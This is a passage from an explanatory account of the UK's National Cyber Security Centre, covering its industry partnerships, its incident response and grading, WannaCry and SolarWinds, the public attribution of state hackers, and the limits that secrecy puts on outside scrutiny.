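The financial sector has gone furthest. UK Finance, the banking trade body, devised the Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre with support from 20 large banks, insurers and exchanges, according to Credit Connect's *Finance industry to launch Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre*. The NCSC and the National Crime Agency agreed to work with it. In November 2025 the British arm of FS-ISAC, a non-profit network founded in 1999 and owned by no government, announced that it had taken over running the centre (FS-ISAC, 2025).

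On an ordinary day, members receive intelligence about threats to the whole sector. During an attack, the centre informs the authorities, brings companies and public bodies together, and circulates advice on limiting the damage, according to FS-ISAC's *Enabling the sector’s defense against systemic threats*. Any British financial institution can apply to join, which also helps the large banks, because a small building society may be the first to notice an attack on a supplier they all use. The NCSC can brief one centre instead of calling hundreds of firms.

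The Bank of England helps run the group that oversees the sector's response plan, and it also regulates many of the members. Hannigan thought regulators had a "chilling effect on information sharing", which is one reason he wanted the NCSC to remain a neutral broker.

### Staff on loan

Industry 100 brings company specialists into the NCSC on secondment. According to The Paypers, it started in October 2016 with a first target of 100 secondees by the end of the 2017–18 financial year. Philip Hammond, then Chancellor, launched it publicly in February 2017. He wanted secondees to test and challenge the government's thinking and take what they learned back to their employers, according to UKAuthority's *National Cyber Security Centre says it still has roles to fill*. Early vacancies included work on the security of web applications, internet-connected devices and telecoms software.

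The NCSC says secondees work for it between one day a week and one day a month while their employers keep paying their salaries. All need Security Check clearance, for which officials examine criminal, financial and MI5 records. This clearance normally allows regular access to secret material but only occasional, supervised access to top secret material. GCHQ's permanent staff need a higher level of vetting, so most secondees probably see little raw intelligence.

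By October 2025 there were 160 secondees, the most so far, including 43 who had joined that year. Energy had overtaken finance as the best-represented part of critical national infrastructure. Because the secondees are part-time, they are equivalent to between 8 and 32 full-time staff in an organisation of more than 1,000. That is too few to make up for a general shortage of engineers, so their value has to come from knowing things the permanent staff don't.

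A few of the secondees' projects are public. They studied the risks to aviation from attacks on satellite navigation and ran workshops on public-private partnership for officials and others from more than 15 countries. They also helped work out how the NCSC could pass data on malicious websites to internet providers through its Share and Defend service.

The NCSC says employers pay the salaries "to maintain independence". This makes secondees financially independent of the NCSC, but leaves them dependent on companies that may sell security products or need to follow the centre's advice. A secondee from a firewall company could favour its technology in new guidance, or hear about a weakness in a competitor's product. Vetting shows whether the government can trust a person with secrets, but not whether an employer's interests will affect that person's judgement.

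Mixed teams offer some protection, because a rival is well placed to notice a sales pitch disguised as technical advice. A witness told Canadian MPs, in evidence published by openparliament.ca, that people from competing companies work alongside each other and government staff on neutral ground. The NCSC doesn't say in its public description of the scheme whether secondees must stay out of work that affects their employers' products. A published rule on this would be more reassuring than the arrangement over pay.

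NCSC hosts rated more than 80% of secondees "valuable", "highly valuable" or "indispensable". The hosts had agreed to take these people, who cost the NCSC no salary, so favourable ratings aren't surprising. The ratings also can't show whether secondees did what Hammond wanted. An example of a secondee who talked the NCSC out of a bad idea would be better evidence of that.

Many companies can't spare a specialist that often. The Cyber League, which dates to 17 January 2024 (Hughes, 2024, *Cyber League*), requires a smaller commitment. Its members join NCSC analysts in workshops and discussion groups about particular threats. According to the NCSC's *Cyber League*, a firm must be prominent in British cyber security and sell security products or services to customers in the UK to join. It must also either cover the full range of threats or victims, or have a strategic role in a critical sector.

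The NCSC invites firms when their expertise suits the subject. This probably makes for better discussions than an open forum, but it means the NCSC chooses which outsiders it hears from.

### Help for start-ups

The NCSC also gave new companies access to its experts, hoping the companies would build products the country needed. The programme began in 2017 and was later called NCSC For Startups. The innovation company Plexal ran it for the centre. More than 70 firms completed it. They went on to raise over £550 million and create more than 1,700 jobs, according to the NCSC.

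Some of that money would have come anyway, because the programme chose promising firms, which investors also look for. CounterCraft, a participant that gathers intelligence on attackers, describes a more direct benefit. It says in Plexal's *NCSC Annual Review 2025* (2025) that talking to NCSC experts helped it find new ways to detect attackers. Plexal had an obvious reason to publish this praise, but CounterCraft names a benefit it could hardly have got from an ordinary investor.

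The NCSC now writes about the programme mostly in the past tense. Plexal still supports the firms that took part, and the two organisations have offered their experience to other government departments.

### Would it help to pool everything?

Hannigan recalls that when the NCSC began, people disagreed widely about how much sharing mattered. Some thought that if every organisation pooled what it knew about threats, the country would be halfway to solving the problem. GCHQ's own experts were less sure, because they thought combining so much data from different and often duplicate sources would be a huge task, and worthwhile only if it led to clear, prioritised action.

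Five hundred companies might report the same fraudulent website, each in a different format, while another 50 report an internet address that turns out to belong to a cloud provider with thousands of innocent customers. Analysts would have to merge the first set and discard the second before telling anyone what to block. Meanwhile, they might miss a single odd report from a water company that matters more than all the others.

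The enthusiasts also had a good argument, since two companies may each see a harmless-looking fragment of the same attack. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Xander Bouwman, Harm Griffioen, Jelle Egbers and colleagues compared the indicators sold by two leading threat intelligence companies. Even for 22 hacking groups that both companies tracked, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators overlapped on average. When both companies had an indicator, one was typically a month behind the other. If specialists see such different parts of the same groups' activity, pooling their data should reveal more of it.

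But the researchers also interviewed 14 security professionals who used such services, and these users cared less about gaps in coverage than about saving their analysts' time. This supports GCHQ's experts, because a defender who is short of time gains little from a longer list.

American experience also suggests that a sharing system can have many members and still depend on a few of them for most of its data. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's free automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

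Companies also complain that they send information to government and get little back, or get it too late. There is little public evidence on how often this happens at the NCSC, though Hannigan, writing from the private sector in 2019, said government had "much more" to do to fulfil its side of the partnership. Secrecy can make the exchange look worse than it is. For example, the NCSC might use one company's report to protect ten others but be unable to tell the first company what happened.

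Some of the NCSC's newer services give companies warnings they can use immediately. With Early Warning, an organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC alerts it to signs of infection or weakness there. The Financial Conduct Authority, a financial regulator, reports in *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* that many members of its cyber groups said they had benefited. Financial firms are better able than most to act on an alert, so a small manufacturer might gain less.

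Share and Defend removes even that step, because internet providers receive the data in near real time and block the sites themselves. In less than a year, the service stopped almost a billion attempts to reach such sites or begin an attack, according to NCSC and BT figures in Security on Screen's *Almost one billion attempts to access malicious sites blocked*. Here the data comes with the clear action that GCHQ's experts had wanted, and households benefit without having to understand an indicator.

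The NCSC wants to automate more of this work through Cyber Shield, and in July 2026 it was seeking AI partners for the project (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). If Cyber Shield's agents are to work inside companies' networks and learn from one another's findings, companies will have to share far more than the suspicious emails they occasionally posted on CiSP.

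## How does it respond to attacks, and who decides to name the state responsible?

A company's report that somebody has just broken into its network is often the most useful information it can give the NCSC. Hannigan admits that he and his colleagues underestimated how many major incidents there would be in the centre's first year, when John Noble, the first director of incident response, had to handle around 600.

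### Sorting the reports

Victims usually report an attack themselves, but sometimes the NCSC knows first, perhaps because GCHQ has seen a foreign group's server receiving data from a British address. Staff then have to ring a company that thinks nothing is wrong. In either case, NCSC staff need to find out what the organisation does, which systems the attacker has reached, whether the attack is still going on and whether anyone else has reported something similar.

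In the year to August 2026, the team received 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its direct support, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. Many of the others needed only written advice or were matters for the police.

The centre originally classified cyber incidents by three levels of severity. In April 2018 it replaced these with six to fit better with how the police worked, according to Computer Weekly's *New cyber incident classification to boost UK response*. The same scale covers incidents affecting a government department, a school or a person at home.

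| Category | Typical case | Who usually leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained loss of essential services, severe economic or social damage, or deaths | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating the technical work |
| 2. Highly significant | Serious harm to central government, essential services, the economy or much of the population | NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious harm to a large organisation or to local government | NCSC, with the National Crime Agency |
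| 4. Substantial | Serious harm to a medium-sized organisation | NCSC or police |
| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organisation | Police |
| 6. Local | Attack on an individual | Local police |

The NCSC calls incidents in the top three categories "nationally significant". The scale ranks incidents by the harm they do, so a crude program that closes hospitals ranks above a sophisticated theft from a small design firm. The victim's size can be a poor guide to that harm. NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* highlights the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company few patients had heard of that ran blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. The hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments.

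### Who does the repairs

The NCSC advises the victim, but a commercial response firm usually does most of the work on the machines. The firm's staff copy disks and activity records, find out how the attacker got in, close that route and help restore systems from backups.

The British Library's experience shows how much of the response is left to the victim. In October 2023 a criminal gang called Rhysida copied about 600 gigabytes of the library's data, encrypted or destroyed many of its servers and demanded a ransom. The library hired the security company NCC Group and took advice from the NCSC. It refused to pay, in line with national policy, and the gang published the data. Readers had no online catalogue until the following January. In its review, the library said it could not simply restore some of its older software, because suppliers no longer supported it or it would not run on secure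 new equipment.

The NCSC can compare attacks on many organisations, whereas a response firm sees only those on its own clients. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations in the latest annual review began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote access service.

Ministers meet when an attack requires decisions beyond the technical response, such as whether to move patients between hospitals or lend money to a manufacturer whose suppliers are going bust. In a category 1 attack, they take charge through COBR, the emergency committee that meets in the Cabinet Office, while the NCSC leads the technical coordination, according to Wired-Gov's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*. A category 2 attack can also go to COBR.

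### WannaCry

The NCSC's first big test came on 12 May 2017, three months after the Queen opened its headquarters. A program called WannaCry began locking computers around the world and demanding $300 in bitcoin to unlock each one.

WannaCry spread without anybody clicking on a link. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software for an old version of the rules Windows computers use to share files and printers. A specially written message could make the receiving computer run an attacker's program. The US National Security Agency had built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit the flaw, and an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it in April 2017. Each infected computer searched its local network and random internet addresses for others with the flaw, then copied WannaCry to them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

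Microsoft had released a fix in March. NHS Digital, which ran much of the health service's technology, told hospitals to install it, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. In *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), the National Audit Office found that the attack had affected at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked devices at 37 of them, and the other 44 suffered disruption, in some cases because they had switched off email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 GP practices.

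The auditors counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and reported an NHS estimate of more than 19,000 in all. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7 and lacked only the update, though people often blame the older Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting.

Saira Ghafur, Søren Kristensen, Kate Honeyford and colleagues later compared hospital records for that week with those for other weeks, in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (2019). Admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, and the researchers found no difference in deaths, though death rates could miss harm to patients whose treatment was delayed. The researchers valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. The health department's estimate of £92 million was mostly for repairing computers afterwards.

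Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in Devon, stopped the spread that same day, largely by accident. He noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a web address of random-looking letters before doing anything else. Nobody owned the address, so he registered it for about £8, hoping to count the infected machines that contacted it. But WannaCry was written to shut down if the address responded. Its creators may have intended this to hinder study, since researchers often run malicious software on a fake network where every address responds. Registering the address did not unlock files that WannaCry had already locked.

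The NCSC worked through the weekend with NHS Digital and the National Crime Agency, and published advice for companies and people at home. Security teams usually block an address that malicious software contacts, but the NCSC told them to leave this one open because the software would carry on encrypting if it could not connect. The NCSC also put Hutchins's account of the discovery on its website. On the Saturday Amber Rudd, the Home Secretary, chaired a COBR meeting. On the Sunday the NCSC warned that more cases could appear when people returned to work, possibly "at a significant scale".

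The warning was sensible, even though the second wave never came. The NCSC's public advice was quick and clear, but it had not stopped the attack. The health service's response was muddled. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it with local organisations. At first nobody was sure who was in charge, and hospital staff without email used their own phones and WhatsApp.

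Writing in 2019, Hannigan says that WannaCry came close in scale to the top category, which the NCSC had not yet needed to use. Ciaran Martin told the *Guardian* in January 2018 that an attack in that category was a matter of "when, not if".

### Counting incidents

The NCSC handled 723 incidents in the year to August 2020, around 200 of them related to coronavirus, according to NCSC (2020). It counted 777 the following year. Later totals have been much lower, probably in part because the centre changed what it counted as an incident.

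| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents that needed support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

In 2025 the total number of incidents hardly changed, but the number of nationally significant ones more than doubled to 204. Eighteen of these were "highly significant", or category 2, nearly 50% more than the year before. CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* gives the right numbers in its text, but its headline wrongly counts all 204 as "highly significant". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), Richard Horne said at the launch that over half the incidents were nationally significant, slightly above the 48% given by the published totals.

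That year's best-known victims were companies. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) describes how criminals attacked the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods in April, and how another attack stopped Jaguar Land Rover from making cars for weeks from the end of August. The carmaker put its direct costs at about £196 million. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that grades cyber attacks on a scale like the one used for hurricanes, estimated the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion, including losses to thousands of suppliers and dealers. The government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to help the company support its suppliers. Constantin reports that the NCSC considers the attack one reason the economy grew by only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025.

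The fall to 80 in 2026 is harder to explain. Earlier that year, Horne said the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, most of them traced to states, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). Four a week would make about 208 a year, so he may have been repeating the average for 2025. The counts depend on what victims report and how the NCSC grades it, so the rise and fall are not a direct measure of the country's security.

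In June 2026 Horne said his teams had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure "and its supporting ecosystem" in the year to May, and that he believed about 75% had links to states (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the speech). The headline of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) misstates both the period, which was a year, and the number of incidents he linked to states, which was about 150.

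Horne's figure doesn't mean that states caused three-quarters of the damage, because many of these intruders break nothing. He described hostile states gaining footholds in British infrastructure that they could use in a future war, and said his agency was often stopping breaches "before their intent becomes clear". If so, officials are linking many intrusions to a state before they know what the intruder wanted.

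### Working out who did it

Investigators start with the traces hacking groups leave when they reuse code, rent servers from the same companies, choose similar victims and keep regular working hours. Three days after WannaCry appeared, Google researcher Neel Mehta pointed out that an early version shared code with a tool used by the Lazarus Group, which researchers had already linked to North Korea.

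Attackers can fake or borrow almost any of these traces. In October 2019 the NCSC and the National Security Agency revealed that Turla, a group widely linked to Russia, had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers and used them to spy on victims in dozens of countries. An investigator who relied only on the servers would have blamed Iran.

Secret intelligence can identify attackers when analysis of their code can't. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian group, in 2014 and taken control of a security camera in the corridor outside its office. Officers could compare the faces of people going in with those of known Russian spies. GCHQ doesn't say whether it has had access this good, but such access explains how a government can be sure of a conclusion while publishing little evidence.

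British analysts express their judgements in standard phrases, and each stands for a range of probability.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probably | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that the Lazarus Group was behind WannaCry, so by its own scale there was a 10% to 20% chance that it was wrong. For the next big attack, NotPetya, it judged the Russian military "almost certainly" responsible.

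Some attributions combine two judgements. In December 2018 the NCSC said that the group APT10 was almost certainly behind a long campaign against technology companies, and that APT10 was highly likely to have a lasting relationship with China's Ministry of State Security. Those phrases stand for probabilities of at least 95% and at least 80%, so if the judgements are independent, the chance that both are right could be as low as 76% (0.95 × 0.80), just above the range for "likely". Journalists usually leave out both phrases and write that Britain has blamed China.

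### The ministers' decision

The NCSC judges who carried out an attack, and ministers decide whether to tell the public. The Foreign Secretary or a junior Foreign Office minister usually makes the announcement, and the NCSC publishes its assessment alongside. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said in a May 2018 speech at the think tank Chatham House that international law does not require a state to name its attacker, or to publish its evidence if it does name one.

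Ministers therefore have plenty of room to weigh the political consequences. An announcement may reveal a source or upset trade talks, and it leads people to ask what Britain will do next. Officials also show the evidence to allies, who must each decide whether they believe it and whether to say so. A joint statement is harder to dismiss as one country's grudge, but it takes longer to agree, and some allies may prefer vaguer wording or drop out.

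Before 2017, British governments rarely named the state behind a cyber attack. In October that year, Ben Wallace, the security minister, told the BBC that the government was as sure as possible that North Korea was behind WannaCry. The government formally blamed North Korea on 19 December, seven months after the attack and just after the White House had done so.

NotPetya struck in June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread through the networks of international companies. It looked like ransomware, but it gave victims no working way to recover their files. It hit the shipping company Maersk and the British consumer goods company Reckitt Benckiser, among others, and the White House later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. On 15 February 2018 Britain blamed the Russian military, and the United States, Australia, Canada and others made similar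 statements within days.

On 4 October 2018, seven months after officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, the NCSC published a list of hacking groups and said they were all the GRU under different names. It linked them to the theft of emails from America's Democratic Party in 2016, the release of athletes' medical records from the World Anti-Doping Agency, and an intrusion at a small British television station. The same day, American prosecutors charged seven GRU officers, and Dutch officials showed photographs of four GRU officers they had caught in April outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with hacking equipment in the boot of a car.

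The hacking group APT10 broke into companies that run computer systems for other businesses, which gave it a route into their clients' networks. In April 2017 the NCSC helped PwC and BAE Systems expose the campaign, but it did not blame the Chinese state. Britain and its allies did so in December 2018, and the Foreign Office accused China of breaking a promise it had made to Britain in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking.

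Naming states then became a regular part of foreign policy.

| Announced | What happened | Whom Britain blamed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Attacks on websites and broadcasters in Georgia | GRU |
| July 2020 | Spying on coronavirus vaccine research | Cozy Bear, as part of Russian intelligence |
| April 2021 | SolarWinds | SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| July 2021 | Break-ins through Microsoft's Exchange email software | Chinese state-backed groups |
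| May 2022 | Attack on Viasat's satellite network as Russia invaded Ukraine | Russia |
| December 2023 | Hacking and leaking aimed at British politics | FSB, Russia's security service |
| March 2024 | Breach at the Electoral Commission, and probing of MPs' email accounts | Groups linked to the Chinese state |
| By November 2026 | Failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 | FSB |

The NCSC said that the last of these could have cut power to 500,000 people, Constantin reports.

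### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sold a program called Orion that large organisations used to monitor their networks. In 2019 hackers got into the company's systems and planted a small program on the computer that built Orion, without changing the stored source code. When a build began, this program swapped one file for a version containing a backdoor, then put the original back.

This deliberately created the kind of mismatch between source code and finished product that had worried the inspectors examining Huawei. SolarWinds then digitally signed the updates, so customers' computers trusted them.

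Up to 18,000 organisations installed the infected versions from March 2020. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then looked up a web address that contained coded information about the network it was in. The hackers used this information to choose targets, and broke further into about 100 companies and nine American federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December while investigating a breach of its own network.

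The NCSC told Orion's users how to check which version they had and what to do if it was infected. Paul Chichester, its director of operations, called the incident "complex" and said officials were still working out whether it had affected the UK. On 15 April 2021 the Foreign Office announced that the SVR was behind the operation, and the NCSC rated this "highly likely". It described the overall effect on Britain as low. Outsiders can't check this because the government named no British victims, but the American agencies were plainly the main targets.

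The United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions the same day, while the UK summoned the Russian ambassador. Attribution came four months after discovery, compared with seven months for WannaCry.

### Does naming a state achieve anything?

The most practical benefit of naming the state responsible is that it warns other potential targets. In July 2020, Britain, the United States and Canada accused the Russian group Cozy Bear of spying on vaccine researchers, and published technical details of its tools so that other laboratories could look for them. The NCSC could have issued those details without naming Russia, but a university is more likely to search its network promptly if it knows that a foreign intelligence service wants its research.

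In May 2021 the NCSC and its American partners reported that Russia's SVR appeared to have reacted to the warning by changing its methods, and had installed a freely available tool called Sliver to keep its access to some networks. The hackers had lost time and some of their tools through being exposed, but they continued their operations.

The best evidence that accusations can change a state's behaviour comes from China and the United States. American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and in September 2015 the two countries' presidents agreed not to steal commercial secrets online. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* (2016) examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups suspected of working from China. It found that successful attacks had fallen sharply since the middle of 2014, soon after the charges and more than a year before the agreement. FireEye also pointed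 to China's reorganisation of its armed forces and the American threat of sanctions, so public accusation was at most one cause. Some groups may also have become better at hiding, and APT10 was attacking technology suppliers during the same period.

Russia's record is less encouraging. The GRU attacked Georgia a year after its exposure in October 2018, and by then the SVR was already inside SolarWinds. If public shame were a strong deterrent, there should have been some visible pause. Supporters can reply that Russia might otherwise have done more, which nobody can rule out.

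Academic studies mostly advise governments to expect less of public attribution. In *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer examine American criminal charges against state hackers and argue that governments should treat them as one tool in a wider strategy rather than judge them on deterrence alone. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets warn that more public attribution is not always better and that governments often understand the risks poorly. They recommend that governments decide case by case, with a clear purpose. Britain's practice partly fits this advice, though ministers seldom say what they expect each announcement to achieve.

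Another argument is that repeated accusations establish rules. United Nations members agreed in 2015 that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but a rule means little if nobody objects when a state breaks it. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) examined 11 major operations and found that governments tended to stay silent or ambiguous about the law. Britain said in its statement on the GRU that the attacks broke international law, but did not say which rule. SolarWinds is a poor case for establishing rules because it looked like espionage, which international law does not clearly forbid and which GCHQ itself carries out. The attack on Poland's grid is a much better case because a power grid is critical infrastructure.

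Attribution can also hurt the victims. The food company Mondelez claimed $100 million from its insurer, Zurich, for damage from NotPetya. In 2018, after governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack, Zurich refused to pay, arguing that the policy excluded "hostile or warlike" acts by a state. The companies fought in court for four years before they settled.

Britain usually doesn't publicly name the state behind an attack. Horne's figures imply about 150 state-linked incidents around British infrastructure in a single year, while ministers publicly blame a state for only a handful of operations. The Record notes that British intelligence has been more guarded than Washington about such intrusions, partly because a public announcement might help the intruders. The NCSC can still privately warn a company that a foreign spy is in its network, and the company can remove the spy without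 anyone publicly naming the country responsible.

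## How open can part of a secret agency be?

A company that gets a call from the NCSC about a spy in its network has to decide whether the caller is genuine. The NCSC offers advice on spotting scammers who claim to work there, linked from the menu above *Understanding the threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review. It can't easily publish a staff directory, as an ordinary department could, because its staff belong to GCHQ and most of them don't use their full names in public.

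In IASME's *Interview with Ciaran Martin, former CEO of the National Cyber Security Centre* (2020), Martin said the hardest part of creating the centre was "building an open subset of a secret organisation". IASME, which runs Cyber Essentials for the NCSC, did not press him on how well he had managed it.

### Showing the reasoning

People who work in technology routinely publish their software and argue about it in public. Hannigan thought the NCSC had to do something similar to earn their respect. Its specialists write blog posts that explain the reasons for their advice, as they did with passwords, and invite readers to disagree. Most posts are anonymous or signed with only part of a name, such as "Paul W".

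Readers can test an argument about passwords without knowing who made it, but they can't find out whether an anonymous author used to work for a company that would benefit from the advice. Hannigan adds that staff who are used to working in secret need confidence to write for the public, and that the NCSC needs a large communications department to support them.

In October 2026 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a public list of questions it would like researchers to work on. The book reveals more than most official publications do, because outsiders, including hostile ones, can learn from it what the agency's experts have yet to solve.

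The NCSC's malware analysis reports are its easiest publications to check. They describe how a malicious program behaves and what traces it leaves, so a company's security staff can look for those traces on their own machines. The annual reviews are harder to check because the NCSC chooses which successes and statistics to include. It also publishes speeches and a podcast, and holds a yearly conference, CYBERUK. The New Statesman reported that the 2017 conference in Liverpool drew 2,300 delegates and 173 speakers.

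The centre's leaders have always used their full names. Martin signed his opening blog post in October 2016 and addressed it to "the taxpayer who pays for us". Ian Levy, the technical director, told an industry event in 2017 that an attack worse than WannaCry was "inevitable", and defended the remark when the New Statesman asked him about it. Richard Horne, the present chief executive, opened his speech at the launch of the NCSC Annual Review 2026 with the story of a woman whose life depends on whether she catches a Tube train (Horne, 2026).

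There is little independent research on how well any of this works. *'Hello, World'* (2020), by Liam McLoughlin, Stephen Ward and Daniel Lomas, examines how GCHQ engaged with the public on Twitter, which it joined in May 2016. But a study of GCHQ's posts can't show what the agency left out of them.

### Two floors near Victoria station

GCHQ's main site in Cheltenham has armed guards and a barbed wire fence. The NCSC's headquarters takes up two floors of Nova South, an inconspicuous glass-walled commercial building in London. Staff can handle top secret material there, but Hannigan says the plan was for most of the work to be unclassified so that people without security clearance could visit.

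He expected several hundred of the NCSC's staff to stay permanently at GCHQ's more secure buildings in Cheltenham and elsewhere. Some of the work would be hard to do in an office full of visitors. In the NCSC's first year, its UK Key Production Authority made 200,000 physical items to protect communications for the armed forces and other government customers.

The John O'Groat Journal's *GCHQ emphasised image over cost in search for NCSC headquarters, report finds* put the cost of the London office at £6.4 million a year, or more than £21,000 a head, which implies about 300 people. The NCSC had 740 staff in 2019, so more than half must have worked somewhere else, unless they shared desks. The public-facing part of the NCSC may therefore be the smaller part.

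The Intelligence and Security Committee thought the NCSC's office cost too much. Property consultants had ranked a Canary Wharf building, already leased by the government, first on their shortlist, and Hencke (2020) reports that similar offices there would have cost half as much. GCHQ preferred Nova South. The national security adviser, Mark Lyall Grant, rejected it as poor value, but George Osborne chose it anyway in May 2016, according to the BBC's *GCHQ put 'image before cost' with new building*. Under the 15-year lease, GCHQ had to find almost £3 million a year from its own budget to cover the difference.

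The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament Report* (2021) reprints the committee's findings with replies. The committee found that GCHQ had changed nine of the ten scores between the shortlist and the business case, and could find no reason for this except to favour Nova South. The government accepted that the scoring should have been better. It also pointed out that the building had hosted 200 events for nearly 9,000 people in 2019, some held by other departments that lacked the space, and called this "unprecedented for an intelligence agency".

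Those figures show that outsiders do come in, but they don't justify the extra rent. GCHQ wanted to be close to Westminster mainly to brief ministers during a major attack. Canary Wharf, where many large banks have offices, would probably have suited a centre that wanted to meet companies at least as well.

### Clearing a secret for release

GCHQ has to remove anything that would give away its source before it warns companies, as in the example of the hacking group's server. A published malware report has to meet a stricter standard than a private warning to a few companies, because the attackers will read the published report too.

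The NCSC can sometimes describe a threat without giving its evidence. When Theresa May called a general election in 2017, the centre organised a briefing within days and invited hundreds of people from political parties and local government, along with suppliers of election software. Martin told the New Statesman that his staff didn't discuss "the classified basis of our knowledge", but showed their guests the threat as they saw it and some easy ways to deal with it. The guests had to take the description of the threat on trust, but they could judge whether the precautions were sensible.

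Routine technical details move faster, through the one-click sharing that Jeremy Fleming announced in 2019. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#CYBERUK19* (2019), he said GCHQ was also sharing intelligence with banks so they could alert customers in real time. He promised to declassify more, including details of malicious software and stolen credit cards on sale online. Paul Chichester added that companies would learn how attackers worked as well as which addresses to block. PortSwigger's *Huawei bosses should put the champagne on ice* noted that the largest businesses stood to receive the most.

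Officials have a strong incentive to release too little. An analyst who exposes a source may have to explain the loss to colleagues who spent years gaining access. If the analyst holds back a warning that would have saved a small manufacturer, the manufacturer will probably never know. Making release quick and routine should help correct this.

Martin described declassification as "a managed risk" whose benefits far outweighed the danger. He may be right, but outsiders can see only some of the benefits and none of the losses. If a hacking group read an NCSC report and closed the gap GCHQ was using to watch it, GCHQ would have good reason not to disclose it.

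### No right to ask

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets people request documents from most British public bodies. It does not cover GCHQ, or the NCSC as part of GCHQ. The NCSC can choose to answer questions, but the Act does not require it to.

The secrecy also extends to other public bodies. Under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000, Section 23* (2000), information they hold is exempt from disclosure if it came from GCHQ, even indirectly, or relates to it. The ICO's *Section 23*, guidance from the regulator that enforces the Act, explains that a public body can withhold this information without showing that its release would do harm. The body does not have to weigh the public interest in releasing it, except for some historical records in the public archives. It can also refuse to say whether it holds the information if the answer would itself reveal something about GCHQ.

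One person asked the Cabinet Office for its guidelines on answering freedom of information requests about cyber attacks. The regulator ruled in *Cabinet Office (Central Government)* (2018) that the department could withhold even the guidelines, but had broken the law by taking more than 20 working days to reply.

There is a reasonable argument for some protection, because companies that tell the NCSC about embarrassing break-ins might stop if competitors could request the records. But the Freedom of Information Act has separate exemptions for confidential information, commercial interests and national security, which other public bodies use routinely. Section 23 lets officials withhold harmless papers along with dangerous ones, without having to justify each refusal.

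For example, in 2019 Matt Kennard of Declassified UK, an investigative news site, asked GCHQ about an NCSC programme for schoolchildren. Declassified UK reported that the NCSC gave him some basic facts but refused an interview with an administrator and a visit to a school, and that GCHQ's press office later stopped answering him. Kennard obtained internal emails about his inquiries through data protection law, which lets people ask for information about themselves. People cannot use that law to find out what the programme costs.

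Historians face the same obstacle. *Return to Neverland* (Murphy and Lomas, 2014) examined how far the Act could help them study British intelligence and noted that the agencies themselves are exempt.

### Figures that don't fit together

Martin told parliamentarians in 2018 that the NCSC's funding was £158 million in 2016–17. Later that year, The Irish Times' *Less fear and more transparency key to fighting cybercrime* reported an initial budget of £250 million for 850 staff. A few months afterwards, Hannigan put the number of staff at 740. The figures may cover different years, or treat staff and equipment shared with the rest of GCHQ differently. Even Hannigan, who had run GCHQ, called the funding opaque.

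Some of the NCSC's claims about attacks are just as hard to check. In *NCSC Annual Review launch 2024* (Horne, 2024), the chief executive relied partly on GCHQ's intelligence when he warned that hostile activity was increasing. His 2026 estimate that states were behind about 75% of infrastructure incidents is hard to check for the same reason. He may have excellent evidence for both statements, but he can't show it to the people he wants to persuade.

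The number of nationally significant incidents fell from 204 to 80, yet as late as April 2026 Horne told the CYBERUK conference that it was "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. The NCSC may have started grading incidents more strictly, but an outsider can't tell from the totals whether it did.

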